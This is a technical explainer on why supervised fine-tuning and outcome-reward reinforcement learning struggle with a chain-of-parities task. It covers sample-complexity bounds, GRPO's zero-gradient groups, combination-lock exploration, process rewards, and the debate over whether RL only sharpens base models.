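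A degree-4 parity over 100 bits has 3.9 million candidates, 240 times as many as the last step of the chain, yet small networks found it with only twice as many examples. This is strong evidence against inferring SFT's failure directly from the formula. We can't tell how much of the difference is due to training time without the number of SFT passes in the failing run.

More data does not always help. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on parities of half the input bits, which are harder to learn than parities of degree 3. When training was fixed at 10,000 updates, adding distinct examples could lower the final accuracy. Accuracy on the training examples was also low, so the transformers were learning too slowly rather than memorising. When Paren lengthened training in proportion to the data, so that every example appeared about 320 times, the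 effect weakened but did not disappear.

Edelman and colleagues saw something similar in their two-layer networks. Success sometimes became less common as the training set grew, then recovered at still larger sizes. They do not explain why, but found that the pattern was sensitive to the strength of weight decay. A chain-of-parities run with 2,000 or 10,000 demonstrations could therefore fail because it trained too briefly, even if it had enough examples.

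### Larger and pretrained models

Edelman and colleagues also extended the SQ bound to cover the size of the network. For a model with $r$ parameters, $T$ updates, gradient tolerance $\tau$ and probability of success $\delta$, they prove that there is some parity about which training can, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, fail to pick up any information if

$$\frac{rT}{\tau^2 \delta} \le \frac{1}{2}\binom{d}{k}$$

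A learner can avoid the bound by having more parameters, more updates or more examples (which reduce $\tau$), or by having a lower chance of success.

For the last step of the chain, the right-hand side is about 8,100. Llama 3.2 1B has roughly a billion parameters, so the left-hand side is more than 100,000 times larger after a single update. The theorem therefore does not rule out success with 1,024 examples, or even with far fewer. Getting from $d^k$ queries to $d^{k-1}$ examples requires assuming that the network's width does not grow with the number of bits, and Llama is too wide to fit that assumption when $d$ is only 47.

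Width helps because a wider network can run more searches in parallel. Each neuron starts with random weights, and a few happen to respond mainly to the relevant bits. Those neurons need fewer examples to detect the pattern, and a wider network has more of them. In experiments by Edelman and colleagues, wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and trained faster. This is contrary to the common expectation that a larger network will memorise a small training set.

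*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) analyzes the two ends of this trade-off. A single suitable neuron can identify any parity of degree $k$ in one round of queries if the tolerance is below about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, which again takes about $d^{k-1}$ examples. A network with about $d^{k-1}$ specially constructed units can identify it with a tolerance that does not shrink as $d$ grows. For degree 3 and 47 bits, the construction has 3,243 units. A larger network can therefore work with a looser tolerance in principle, but the construction chooses its units for this task, while ordinary training has to find useful ones by chance.

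Most of these theorems also concern fully connected networks, where every input feeds every neuron of the first layer. Transformers use attention, which lets the model select particular positions in the text. Paren cites a 2025 theoretical result that a single attention head, the unit that does this selecting, can efficiently find the relevant bits of a parity when a comparable fully connected network can't. This advantage does not reliably carry over to training in practice. In Paren's own experiments, the transformers struggled with the most complex parities, while the fully connected networks kept improving with more data.

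Pretraining also changes the problem, because the theorems assume random initial weights with no preference for any set of bits, whereas a language model has learned from text that nearby tokens often matter most. For $Z_{16}$, the two closest tokens, $Y_{16}$ and $Z_{15}$, are both relevant. A model that already computed their XOR would have to find only one more bit among 45. This remaining problem would have degree 1, so it would be easy for gradient training because there would be no hidden combination to discover. Edelman and colleagues prove a version of this for individual neurons. A neuron that starts with $s$ of the relevant bits needs only as many examples as a parity of degree $k - s$.

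A pretrained model may not have such a helpful habit. It may instead have learned to continue bit strings by copying or repeating patterns, which would not help here. The lower bounds don't apply to a learner with the right prior knowledge, so only an experiment can show whether Llama had it.

The lower bounds by Abbe and colleagues cover learners that receive noisy averages over the whole distribution, and they point out that SGD on one example at a time falls outside this class. In principle it can do more, and Barak and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent can solve parities with a very unusual architecture and sufficiently precise gradients. Ordinary networks, however, have behaved much more like SQ learners. Barak and colleagues trained many types of network, including transformers, on fresh examples of parities with up to 30 bits and degrees up to 4. The networks learned the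 parities, but the number of updates grew as a power of the number of bits, and that power was higher for higher degrees.

### Predictions for longer chains

The theory predicts how difficulty grows with length better than it predicts what happens with 1,024 demonstrations. Amani and colleagues' claim is about growth. They argue that SFT fails when the number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to $L$, apart from logarithmic factors. The last step of a chain of length $L$ has $3L - 1$ visible bits, so the number of demonstrations needed when training on fresh examples grows roughly as $9L^2$. Whatever the constants, a number that grows in proportion to $L$ must eventually fall short. This also holds under the conjecture for reused examples, where the number needed grows as $L^{1.5}$.

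The chain length at which a small set of demonstrations falls short is much less certain. The experiment used 64 demonstrations per step of chain length. If that ratio stayed fixed and the constants were 1, there would be enough data for chains of up to seven steps when training on fresh examples, and up to about 150 when reusing examples. Amani and colleagues tested only length 16, which lies between these limits, so the theory is compatible with either success or failure there.

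Measuring accuracy on each $Z$ bit after SFT, for several lengths and training set sizes, would test the explanation directly. If sample complexity is the cause, later bits should be harder to learn than earlier ones, and the number of demonstrations needed should grow faster than the length. If many more passes over the same 1,024 demonstrations were enough to teach the rule, the original failure was caused by too little training rather than too few examples.

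## Why random exploration finds no reward

When demonstrations are scarce, RL can use the model's own correct outputs as additional training examples. But the model has to produce some correct outputs first. On the chain-of-parities task, it starts by guessing, and at length 16 a guess is right once in 65,536 attempts on average. The model learns almost nothing from the other attempts because of how RL updates it.

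### The update when every rollout fails

RL changes the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average reward $J$ of the outputs it writes. For a prompt $x$ and a reward $R(y)$, this average is a sum over all possible outputs, which is far too long to compute. But $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, so the gradient of the sum is itself an average over the model's own outputs, and a sample is enough to estimate it:

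$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

This is the policy gradient ("policy" is the RL term for whatever chooses the actions, here the model). The factor $\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction SFT would move the model if $y$ were a demonstration. When the reward is 0 or 1, failures add nothing to the average, so the update amounts to SFT on the model's own correct outputs.

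If the model succeeds with probability $q$, the policy gradient is $q$ times the average SFT gradient over its correct outputs. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves a more general form of this relation. For a model that guesses on the chain-of-parities, $q$ is 1/65,536.

GRPO, the algorithm in the failing run, replaces the reward with an advantage. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and computes

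$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail. Every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every numerator is 0. (The standard deviation is 0 too, so a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) All eight advantages are zero, and so is the gradient.

If one of the eight succeeds, the mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8$, or about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so the update makes the correct output more likely and the seven wrong ones less likely. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with $k$ correct rollouts the update is

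$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad 0 < k < G$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average of $\nabla \log p$ over the correct rollouts and $\bar{s}_-$ is the average over the wrong ones. For eight rollouts, the factor in front is 0.33 with one success, which is two-thirds of its maximum of 0.5 with four successes.

A group is useless if its rollouts all fail or all succeed, which happens with probability $(1-q)^G + q^G$ for success rate $q$ and group size $G$. For groups of eight, that is 17% at a success rate of 20% and 66% at a success rate of 5%. Some useless groups are normal, and Bay and Yearick estimate the share at 44% for groups of eight, using measured solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems. At a success rate of 1 in 65,536, only about one group in 8,192 contains a success.

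Several variants of the algorithm treat these groups differently, but none removes the problem:

- DAPO discards groups without disagreement and samples new ones. For a model that guesses on the chain-of-parities, it would have to sample about 8,192 groups to keep one.
- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages over the successful rollouts instead of all of them, so a lone success among eight counts in full rather than as one-eighth. With no success, the update is still zero.
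- The original GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has a second term that stays active when all advantages are zero. It pulls the model towards a reference model, usually the one RL started from, which is no help in finding something new.

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) score each success as +1 and each failure as −1, without subtracting the group mean. A group in which every answer fails then still produces an update, which makes those answers less likely. With groups of four, their method reached 73.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28.4% for a standard method.

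Penalizing wrong outputs probably doesn't help much when successes are extremely rare. The average of $\nabla \log p$ over a model's own outputs is always zero, so penalizing all of them equally has no effect on average. Probability taken from one wrong output mostly goes to other wrong outputs. This leaves the same tiny policy gradient, with more noise.

### How long a success takes

Suppose, as for the ledger, that a task has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, provided the earlier ones were right. The chance of a fully correct output is the product of $n$ equal factors, $q = p^n$. Let $W$ be the average number of attempts until the first success. The first attempt always counts, and with probability $1-q$ it fails and the wait starts again:

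$$W = 1 + (1-q)W, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = \frac{1}{q} = p^{-n}$$

| Steps | Accuracy per step | Chance of success | Average wait (attempts) | Groups of eight with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.0015% | 65,536 | 0.012% |
| 16 | 0.9 | 18.5% | 5.4 | 81% |
| 16 | 0.99 | 85% | 1.2 | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 0.5 | about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ | about $10^{30}$ | practically none |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.0027% | about 38,000 | 0.02% |
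| 100 | 0.99 | 37% | 2.7 | 97% |

The difficulty depends on both the task's length and the model's accuracy per step. A model with 90% accuracy per step can easily start RL on a 16-step task, but on a 100-step task its odds of success are almost as bad as those of a model that guesses at every step of the 16-step task. When successes are rare, there is also a 37% chance of seeing none in the average number of attempts needed for a first success.

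A larger group is more likely to contain a success, but the average number of rollouts needed per success stays the same. On the chain-of-parities task, a group would need about 45,000 rollouts to have an even chance of containing a success.

### Late, rare and misleading rewards

People use "sparse reward" for several situations that have quite different effects on learning.

A reward that arrives only at the end of the output is not a great obstacle in itself. If a model gets the final answer right 20% of the time, 83% of its groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures to compare.

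The film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues used a reward of this kind. The reward came equally late in every case, but the results depended on the starting success rate. Models that were first given SFT on the quotation began RL with success rates between 8% and 43%, and all finished above 92%. Among the models without this training, the one that started at 3.5% stayed on a plateau for about 40 updates before its success rate rose sharply. One that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples stayed at zero.

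In the second situation, the model hardly ever obtains the reward, as on the chain-of-parities. Partial progress raises the average reward there, but by too little to notice. If the model learned to get one $Z$ bit right every time, its success rate would double, from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 32,768. With 2,048 rollouts per update, it would go from one success every 32 updates to one every 16. Getting every $Z$ bit right 60% of the time instead of 50% would make successes 18 times as common, but still only about one in 3,500 rollouts would succeed.

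A third reason is that the learner cannot reach the reward by following partial improvement. *PC-PG* (2020) describes a test problem in which an agent must take many correct actions in a row to reach a large reward. Each correct action carries a small penalty, while a wrong one carries none and leads to a dead end. An agent that follows the immediate feedback learns to choose the dead end. The feedback is frequent, but it leads the agent away from the large reward. Denser rewards therefore help only if they lead towards a solution.

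### Combination locks and the blind cliff walk

RL researchers studied tasks with a single rewarded sequence of actions long before they used RL to train language models. The standard example is the combination lock, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes as a chain of $H$ states. As in the Blind Cliffwalk, a wrong action ends the attempt, and the only reward comes at the end of the chain.

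A common way to explore is to usually take the action that currently looks best and occasionally take a random one. This works fairly well when each decision is separate and gets its own reward. On the lock, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with $H$, because the agent has to guess all $H$ actions correctly in a single attempt before it sees any reward.

An agent can do much better if it notices where it went wrong. It can repeat the longest sequence that has worked so far and then try the other action at the point of failure. It fails at most once at each state, so a lock with 16 states takes at most 17 attempts instead of an average of 65,536.

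This strategy depends on the learner being able to see when it has failed. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the ordinary lock is easy for a learner that can see the jump to the "bad" part of the chain, and constructs a version that hides the jump. This version assigns states to the good or bad chain at random, and the learner can tell them apart only by the reward at the end.

The chain-of-parities with an outcome reward is closer to the hidden version. A wrong $Z$ bit looks like any other bit, and the model keeps writing to the end. Seeking unfamiliar states would not help either, since nearly every string of random bits is unfamiliar.

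*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that a standard policy-gradient method needed on the order of $2^N$ steps to solve a Blind Cliffwalk of length $N$. Starting the agent at points along a demonstration reduced this to roughly $N^2$. Training on partial solutions applies the same idea to language models.

### What a lucky success is worth

A rewarded rollout is, in effect, one more demonstration. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe a version of RL that makes this literal: sample outputs until $B$ of them are correct, then run an SFT update on those $B$. At a success rate of $p^n$, this takes $B \times p^{-n}$ attempts on average. A rule that takes $m$ demonstrations to learn will therefore cost about

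$$m \times p^{-n}$$

attempts if the model has to find all of them itself. The first factor is the sample complexity of the rule and the second is the price of each example. SFT fails when $m$ is larger than the set of demonstrations, and RL then has to buy the rest at this price.

By a rough estimate, a model trained by gradient descent on fresh examples needs about 2,200 demonstrations to learn the last step of the chain-of-parities, and this model had 1,024. Finding the other 1,200 or so by guessing would take about 78 million rollouts, which is between 4 and 30 times what the failing run probably used. The estimate of 2,200 is uncertain, but the number of rollouts grows only in proportion to the number of missing demonstrations, whereas each additional step in the chain doubles the rollouts needed to find each one.

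The formula assumes that the number of attempts needed to find a reward stays constant, but this number falls as the model improves. The calculation therefore applies best to the period before the model has learned anything useful. The flat reward curve suggests that this period lasted the entire run.

One lucky success may do little to help RL learn the chain-of-parities, because each input has 65,536 valid outputs. A guessing model writes any particular 32-bit output with a probability of 1 in 4.3 billion, so 4.3 billion attempts at one input produce 65,536 successes on average. If an update makes the lucky output ten times as likely and changes nothing else, that average rises to only 65,545. On the film quotation, one success is roughly enough to get RL going, because every success is the same string and each one makes the next more likely.

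A correct guess can bring a larger benefit only by teaching the model about the rule, and it teaches no more than any other demonstration. A wrong output adds very little information because it shows only that at least one $Z$ bit was wrong, which was already 99.998% certain for a model that guesses.

### Flat reward curves in practice

In the parity experiment, the reward of 0.1 for a correctly formatted output leads only to a plateau. The model can learn the format as long as some rollouts have the wrong number of bits, because rewards then differ within groups. The small reward doesn't slow this learning, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven rollouts score 0.1 and one scores 0, the malformed one gets an advantage of −2.65, while a lone correct answer would get +2.65.

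Once every rollout has the right format, they all score 0.1 and the advantages become zero. SFT had already taught the model the format, so the failing run began at about this point.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes the same pattern in mathematics, in which the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. Verma recommends rewarding format only when the answer is correct. This prevents format gains from looking like progress, but if correct answers almost never occur, the reward stays near zero.

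One of Verma's runs had a reward of exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far too hard for the base model, so every attempt failed and no group produced a gradient. Verma switched to an easier task that gradually increased in difficulty, and now checks before training that some groups contain both successes and failures, which takes little compute. If 1,000 attempts produce no success, the average success rate is probably below 0.3%.

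A model can get zero reward on a task that isn't too hard for it if a token limit cuts off its answers. On an arithmetic puzzle, Verma found that a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer before it was complete. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model came close to the maximum reward.

In another run, on competition mathematics, about 70% of the steps had no reward and no gradient. Verma nearly stopped the run, but the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48, and the model was learning from them. A model can still learn despite long stretches without reward if groups with mixed rewards keep appearing.

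### When the reward reveals one step at a time

RL normally samples from the current model, so its training data should improve as the model does. Nishikawa and Suzuki (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, work out how much this can help. In their mathematical model, the reward has many levels, each adding less than the one before. A level becomes visible only after the output gets the earlier levels right, much as the second difficulty in a proof may appear only after the first is resolved.

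Adaptive sampling draws outputs from the current model, while fixed sampling keeps drawing them from the starting distribution. Under fixed sampling, the share of outputs that reach level $k$ shrinks exponentially with $k$, as in the $p^n$ calculation. Under adaptive sampling, a model that has learned the early levels keeps producing outputs that satisfy them, and some of these regularly reach the next level. The number of samples needed to learn each new level then grows only as a power of $k$.

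The analysis is minimax, meaning that it considers the lowest regret the best possible algorithm can guarantee on the hardest reward of this type. Regret is the gap between the trained model's average reward and the best achievable average reward. Suppose level $k$ is worth an amount proportional to $1/k^2$, the number of prompts is fixed, and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. After $n$ reward observations, the regret falls roughly as $n^{-1/5}$ with adaptive sampling, but no faster than $1/\log n$ with fixed sampling.

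Adaptive sampling needs 32 times as many observations to halve the regret. Fixed sampling needs roughly the square of the original number, so a learner with a million observations would need about a trillion. This limit on fixed sampling applies even with noiseless rewards and unlimited computing. These are theorems about an idealised learner, and the paper contains no experiments.

A task with many sequential steps therefore doesn't always require exponentially many attempts. But Nishikawa and Suzuki stress that their learner can adapt because its reward is graded. It can also ask for the average reward of a partial output. With an outcome reward on the chain-of-parities, getting the first step right earns no visible reward, so training doesn't make outputs that begin correctly more likely. RL draws new samples after every update, but until the model changes, they come from practically the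 same distribution as before.

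## Why reinforcement learning after supervised training can still fail

SFT and RL seem to have complementary weaknesses, so the natural plan is to run SFT on the few available demonstrations and then RL. This plan failed on the chain-of-parities task but works very well on other tasks. Its success depends heavily on how likely the model is to produce a fully correct output when RL begins.

### What supervised training has to achieve

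Before RL starts, SFT only needs to raise the chance of a fully correct output from exponentially small to merely small. Suppose a training run can make 1,000 attempts for each success. On a task with 16 steps, the model then has to get each step right about 65% of the time, because $0.65^{16}$ is about 1/1,000. With 100 steps it needs about 93%, and with 500 steps about 98.6%. So on a long task, SFT has to teach each step almost perfectly before RL can add anything.

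Clay and colleagues used SFT to raise the model's chance of success before RL. They trained it on the correct solution to the competition problem where RL with an outcome reward had reached only 10%. The model then began RL at 27% and finished at 86% with the same reward. Because SFT had shown the model the answer to its only test problem, the gain reflects a better start rather than general skill.

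### Support and the likelihood quantile

Researchers often call the outputs RL can reach the base model's support. In probability theory, a distribution's support is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. This definition doesn't identify which outputs RL can reach, because a language model normally gives every possible string some tiny probability.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) uses a more practical definition of the support, based on how the base model's chance of a correct output shrinks as the output length $N$ grows. A prompt is on the support if that chance is at worst polynomially small in $N$, such as $1/N^2$. It is off the support if the model does not do significantly better than uniform guessing, so that the chance shrinks exponentially, like $2^{-N}$. At $N = 100$, these examples give one success in 10,000 attempts and one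 in about $10^{30}$. There is no sharp line between the two cases at a single fixed length.

The same base model can have some prompts on its support and others off it, and an average success rate hides the difference. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu therefore define the likelihood quantile. For a base model $q$ and a correct output $y^*(x)$ for each prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon) = \sup\left\{\alpha : \Pr_x\big(q(y^*(x) \mid x) \le \alpha\big) \le \varepsilon\right\}$$

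If the prompts are ranked from lowest to highest by the model's chance of answering them correctly, the likelihood quantile at $\varepsilon$ is the chance at the point a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way up the ranking.

Suppose a model has a 1/2 chance of answering correctly on 95% of prompts and a 1/65,536 chance on the other 5%. Its average success rate of 47.5% seems high for the start of RL, but its likelihood quantile falls from 0.5 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to 1/65,536 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. RL can reduce the error to 10% without solving any of the hard prompts, but to reach 1% it has to solve most of them.

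Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also estimated the quantile for two real models, Qwen3-8B-Base and its post-trained version Qwen3-8B, from 64 outputs on each of 500 mathematics problems. Post-training raised the quantile over most of the range of $\varepsilon$, but for small enough $\varepsilon$ it was zero for both models. These results are only an illustration, because 64 samples can barely distinguish a chance of one in 1,000 from one in a billion, and Qwen3-8B's post-training involved more than RL.

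### The base-model barrier

The main results of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu concern a much simpler learner than a language model. Each prompt has exactly one correct output of $N$ tokens, and each token is one of $k$ choices. The learner scores every possible next token with a weighted sum of features and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_w(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}) \propto \exp\big(\langle w, \phi(x, y_1, \ldots, y_i)\rangle\big)$$

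Training changes only the weights $w$ and leaves the features $\phi$ frozen. In a language model, these features would come from all the layers before the last. The task has a margin $\gamma$, meaning that some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token at least $\gamma$ above every wrong one whenever the earlier tokens are correct. The feature vectors have length at most 1, so $\gamma$ is small, and a smaller margin means a harder task.

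With $n$ demonstrations and a suitable learning rate, SGD reaches an error of about $1/(\gamma^2 n)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ demonstrations, any learner of this kind does no better than guessing on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the prompts from some distribution. Its chance of answering one of those prompts correctly is at most $k^{-N}$.

For $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the threshold is about 8,000 demonstrations. With fewer, 5% of the prompts may be hopeless for RL. With clearly more, supervised training alone reduces the error to 5%, and RL has little left to improve at that level. In the worst case, then, there is almost no range where SFT teaches too little to solve the task but enough for RL to start learning.

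The cost of RL depends on where a prompt starts. If the base model's chance of a correct output is at least $\alpha$, a policy-gradient method reaches error $\varepsilon$ after about $(1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ checks. For prompts off the support, $1/\alpha$ is of order $k^N$. A matching lower bound covers every method that learns from the base model and from outcome checks on its own attempts, so a cleverer RL algorithm would not help in the worst case. (The lower bound assumes a margin below $1/N$.)

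With a process reward, the learner no longer needs exponentially many tries. If a checker can confirm after each token that the output so far is correct, the learner can try tokens in the first position until one passes, keep it, and move on to the second. Each position takes about $k$ tries, so finding a correct output takes on the order of $Nk$ checks instead of $k^N$. The base model only needs a reasonable chance of choosing the right next token after a correct beginning, and even random guessing gives it a $1/k$ chance.

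For $k = 2$ and $N = 16$, the two figures are 65,536 and 32. Doubling the length to 32 tokens raises the first to 4.3 billion and the second only to 64. The full bounds also include the margin and the target error. With both at 0.05 and all constants and logarithms set to 1, the learner needs about 26 million checks with an outcome reward and about 21,000 with a process reward. Both cases can use the same number of different prompts, around 8,000, so the process reward reduces the number of attempts per prompt.

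Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested this on an artificial task with outputs of 128 tokens, 32 choices per token and prompts in 32 clusters. After supervised training, the typical prompt in 4 of the clusters had a chance below $10^{-12}$ of getting a correct output. RL then ran for 4,000 updates of 1,024 outputs each. With an outcome reward, prompts with better starting chances improved but none of the four clusters did, and the overall error levelled off. Success on the easier prompts evidently did not carry over to the hardest ones in this task. With a process reward, the average chance of a correct output in the four clusters rose and the overall error kept falling.

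Partial credit also helped in the film-quotation experiment. The model that started at 0.5% and stalled at 10% reached nearly 50% when Clay and colleagues instead rewarded it for outputs that needed fewer character changes to match the quotation. The experiment is an easier version of the same problem, because a starting chance of 0.5% is far from exponentially small.

### How far the theorem fits the chain-of-parities

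The figures of 65,536 and 32 also apply to the chain-of-parities at length 16. If a checker marked each $Z$ bit immediately and let a guessing model redraw the wrong ones, the model would need two draws per $Z$ bit on average, or 32 in total, instead of 65,536 attempts at the whole sequence. By the estimate for fresh examples, roughly 1,200 demonstrations are missing. Finding them with the checker would take about 38,000 checks instead of 78 million rollouts, though the model would still need the same number of examples to learn the rule.

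The theorem does not cover this task, because it assumes one correct output per prompt and each input here has 65,536. Applying the formula $k^N$ to all 32 output bits would give odds of one in 4.3 billion, but the true odds depend only on the $Z$ bits. The $Y$ bits also cannot satisfy the margin condition, since neither value of a $Y$ bit is wrong.

The frozen features are a bigger difference. No weighted sum of three separate bits gives their parity, so the margin condition could hold for the $Z$ bits only if the features already included the right combination of bits. Finding that combination is the hard part of the chain-of-parities task, and the theorem leaves it out. The theorem shows that SFT followed by RL can fail even when the features are good.

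The result is also worst-case: it shows that supervised training followed by RL fails on some task of this kind, not that it fails on most. In a favourable task, what the model learns on easy prompts helps with hard ones. The chain-of-parities task is favourable in that the same rule applies to every input. But at a fixed length, a guessing model is equally likely to be right on every input, so RL has no easy inputs to start from.

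### When rare correct chains are enough

Reinforcement learning (RL) after supervised training worked in the parity experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues. A quarter of the training sequences were long, listing the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave the answer immediately. With 50 input bits, after about 10 million sequences of next-token training, the model was still right only about half the time under greedy decoding (taking the most likely token at every step). RL from the later checkpoints reached 100% with a tiny fraction of that number of sequences.

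The model had already learned more than its 50% accuracy suggests. Each step in a long sequence combines the previous parity with one more bit. The transformer easily learned this degree-2 parity, but it never learned the degree-50 parity that a short sequence requires in a single step. When sampling from its probabilities instead of decoding greedily, the model wrote a long, correct chain about 25% of the time and a short guess otherwise. Half the guesses were right, so its sampled accuracy was $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5$, or 62.5%.

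Greedy decoding fails whenever fewer than a third of the sequences are long. Let $p$ be the share of long ones. A long sequence always begins by copying the first input bit, because the parity of one bit is the bit itself. A short one begins with the answer, which happens to equal the first input bit half the time. After writing that bit, the model has to decide whether to continue or stop. If its probabilities match the training data, it continues with probability

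$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This exceeds one half only if $p$ is above 1/3. At $p = 0.25$ it is 40%, so the most likely choice is to stop, and the model gives the first input bit as its answer. Runs with 25 bits showed about the same threshold.

RL only has to push the share of long outputs past this threshold. In the simplest version, the trainer keeps the correct outputs and runs SFT on them. This keeps all the long outputs but only half of the short ones, so the new share of long outputs is again $2p/(1+p)$. The odds of a long output, $p/(1-p)$, double each round. Starting from a share of 25%, one round is enough to pass one third. Starting from 1% takes six rounds, and starting from one in a million takes only 19.

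Each round still needs enough samples to include some long outputs, which takes a lot of compute when only one output in a million is long. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the method is efficient as long as the share of long demonstrations is not exponentially small in the number of bits. Their proof covers a linear model with a reward that checks the whole chain, but the transformers also learned with GRPO and a reward for the final answer alone.

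RL works only if supervised training has already taught the model the long method. Some of the parity runs that switched to RL too early produced longer outputs without becoming accurate. The same requirement applied to multiplication, where the long sequences spelled out the schoolbook calculation. With five-digit numbers and a quarter of the examples long, RL quickly raised greedy accuracy from close to zero. With seven-digit numbers and a tenth of the examples long, none of the three runs learned the long calculation, even after 38 hours on a GPU, and RL failed.

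### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

In the parity experiment, RL increased how often the model used a method it already had. Yue and colleagues argue that current RL improves reasoning almost entirely in this way, which is known as sharpening. They compared RL-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

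In one RL training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 helped only slightly. By contrast, a model trained with SFT on solutions from a stronger model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. New demonstrations can therefore expand the set of problems a model can solve, which RL on its own outputs did not do.

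But pass@k is only a rough measure of support. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts counts as unsolved in 97% of tests with 256 attempts, but an RL run with 10,000 attempts at it would probably find a solution. RL could then turn an "unsolvable" problem into an easy one without contradicting the theorem. Pass@k can also count a problem as solved because of a lucky guess. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniform guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

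Later work on mathematics mostly agrees with Yue and colleagues. In *What Broke & Why*, RL on a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released RL models with their starting models, which all already wrote long chains of thought. Under tight token limits, 82% of the change in accuracy came from changes in how many answers the models finished within the limit. With enough tokens, the gains came mainly from being right more often on problems the starting model could already solve.

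Yang also counted the points that RL models gained on problems their starting models had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, then subtracted the points lost in the reverse case. The net gain was at most 2.1 points on any of four problem sets. This count can include problems the starting model could sometimes solve, since a model with a 5% success rate fails all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. The small gain is therefore fairly strong evidence for sharpening. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, just 3.5% were confirmed when Yang resampled or read the answers.

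Memory for facts shows a similar pattern. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), RL made models much better at recalling facts within a few attempts, but their lead over the original models shrank as the number of attempts approached 256.

"Sharpening" can also mean, more literally, making likely outputs even more likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 competition problems, where RL had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They sampled from the base model with a method that favours outputs to which it already assigns high probability. This did no better than greedy decoding. They then generated text with the base model but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These switches occurred at only 4% of positions but recovered about 90% of the gain.

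So the base model could carry out most of the reasoning but tended to make the wrong choice at certain points. In answers averaging about 6,200 tokens, 4% is around 250 tokens. Many of these probably affect only style, but a few dozen that affect the reasoning would be enough to make a correct solution very rare. If a solution depended on 20 decisions and the base model got each right half the time, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. Whether RL "adds" anything in such a case depends partly on how "adds" is defined.

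The best evidence that RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve comes from outside competition mathematics. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model that learned to write formal program specifications through SFT and then RL. Within 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved 85.7% of the test problems and the RL model 96.3%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and missed one that the SFT model solved. The SFT model solved fewer problems with 256 attempts than the RL model did with eight. The gap had begun to narrow, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the RL model had few problems left to solve.

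RL also seems to add more when a model acts over many turns, a setting that Yue and colleagues left open. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This lead did not come from every action being better. When both models faced the same situation in a coding task, the RL model chose the better action 46.8% of the time, but this rose to 67.3% after the researchers inserted an error.

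Zhu and colleagues also measured how probable the RL model's behaviour was under the base model. Yue and colleagues had made a similar measurement on solutions to two problems and found that the base model gave the RL model's solutions high probability per token. In the agent experiment, individual actions were also plausible under the base model, but whole runs were not. The RL model typically gave a complete successful run about $10^{99}$ times the probability that the base model did. Much of that factor may reflect wording, and many different runs can solve the same task, so the base model's success rate was not lower by anything like that factor. But the result shows that average probability per token is a poor guide to how likely a long output is.

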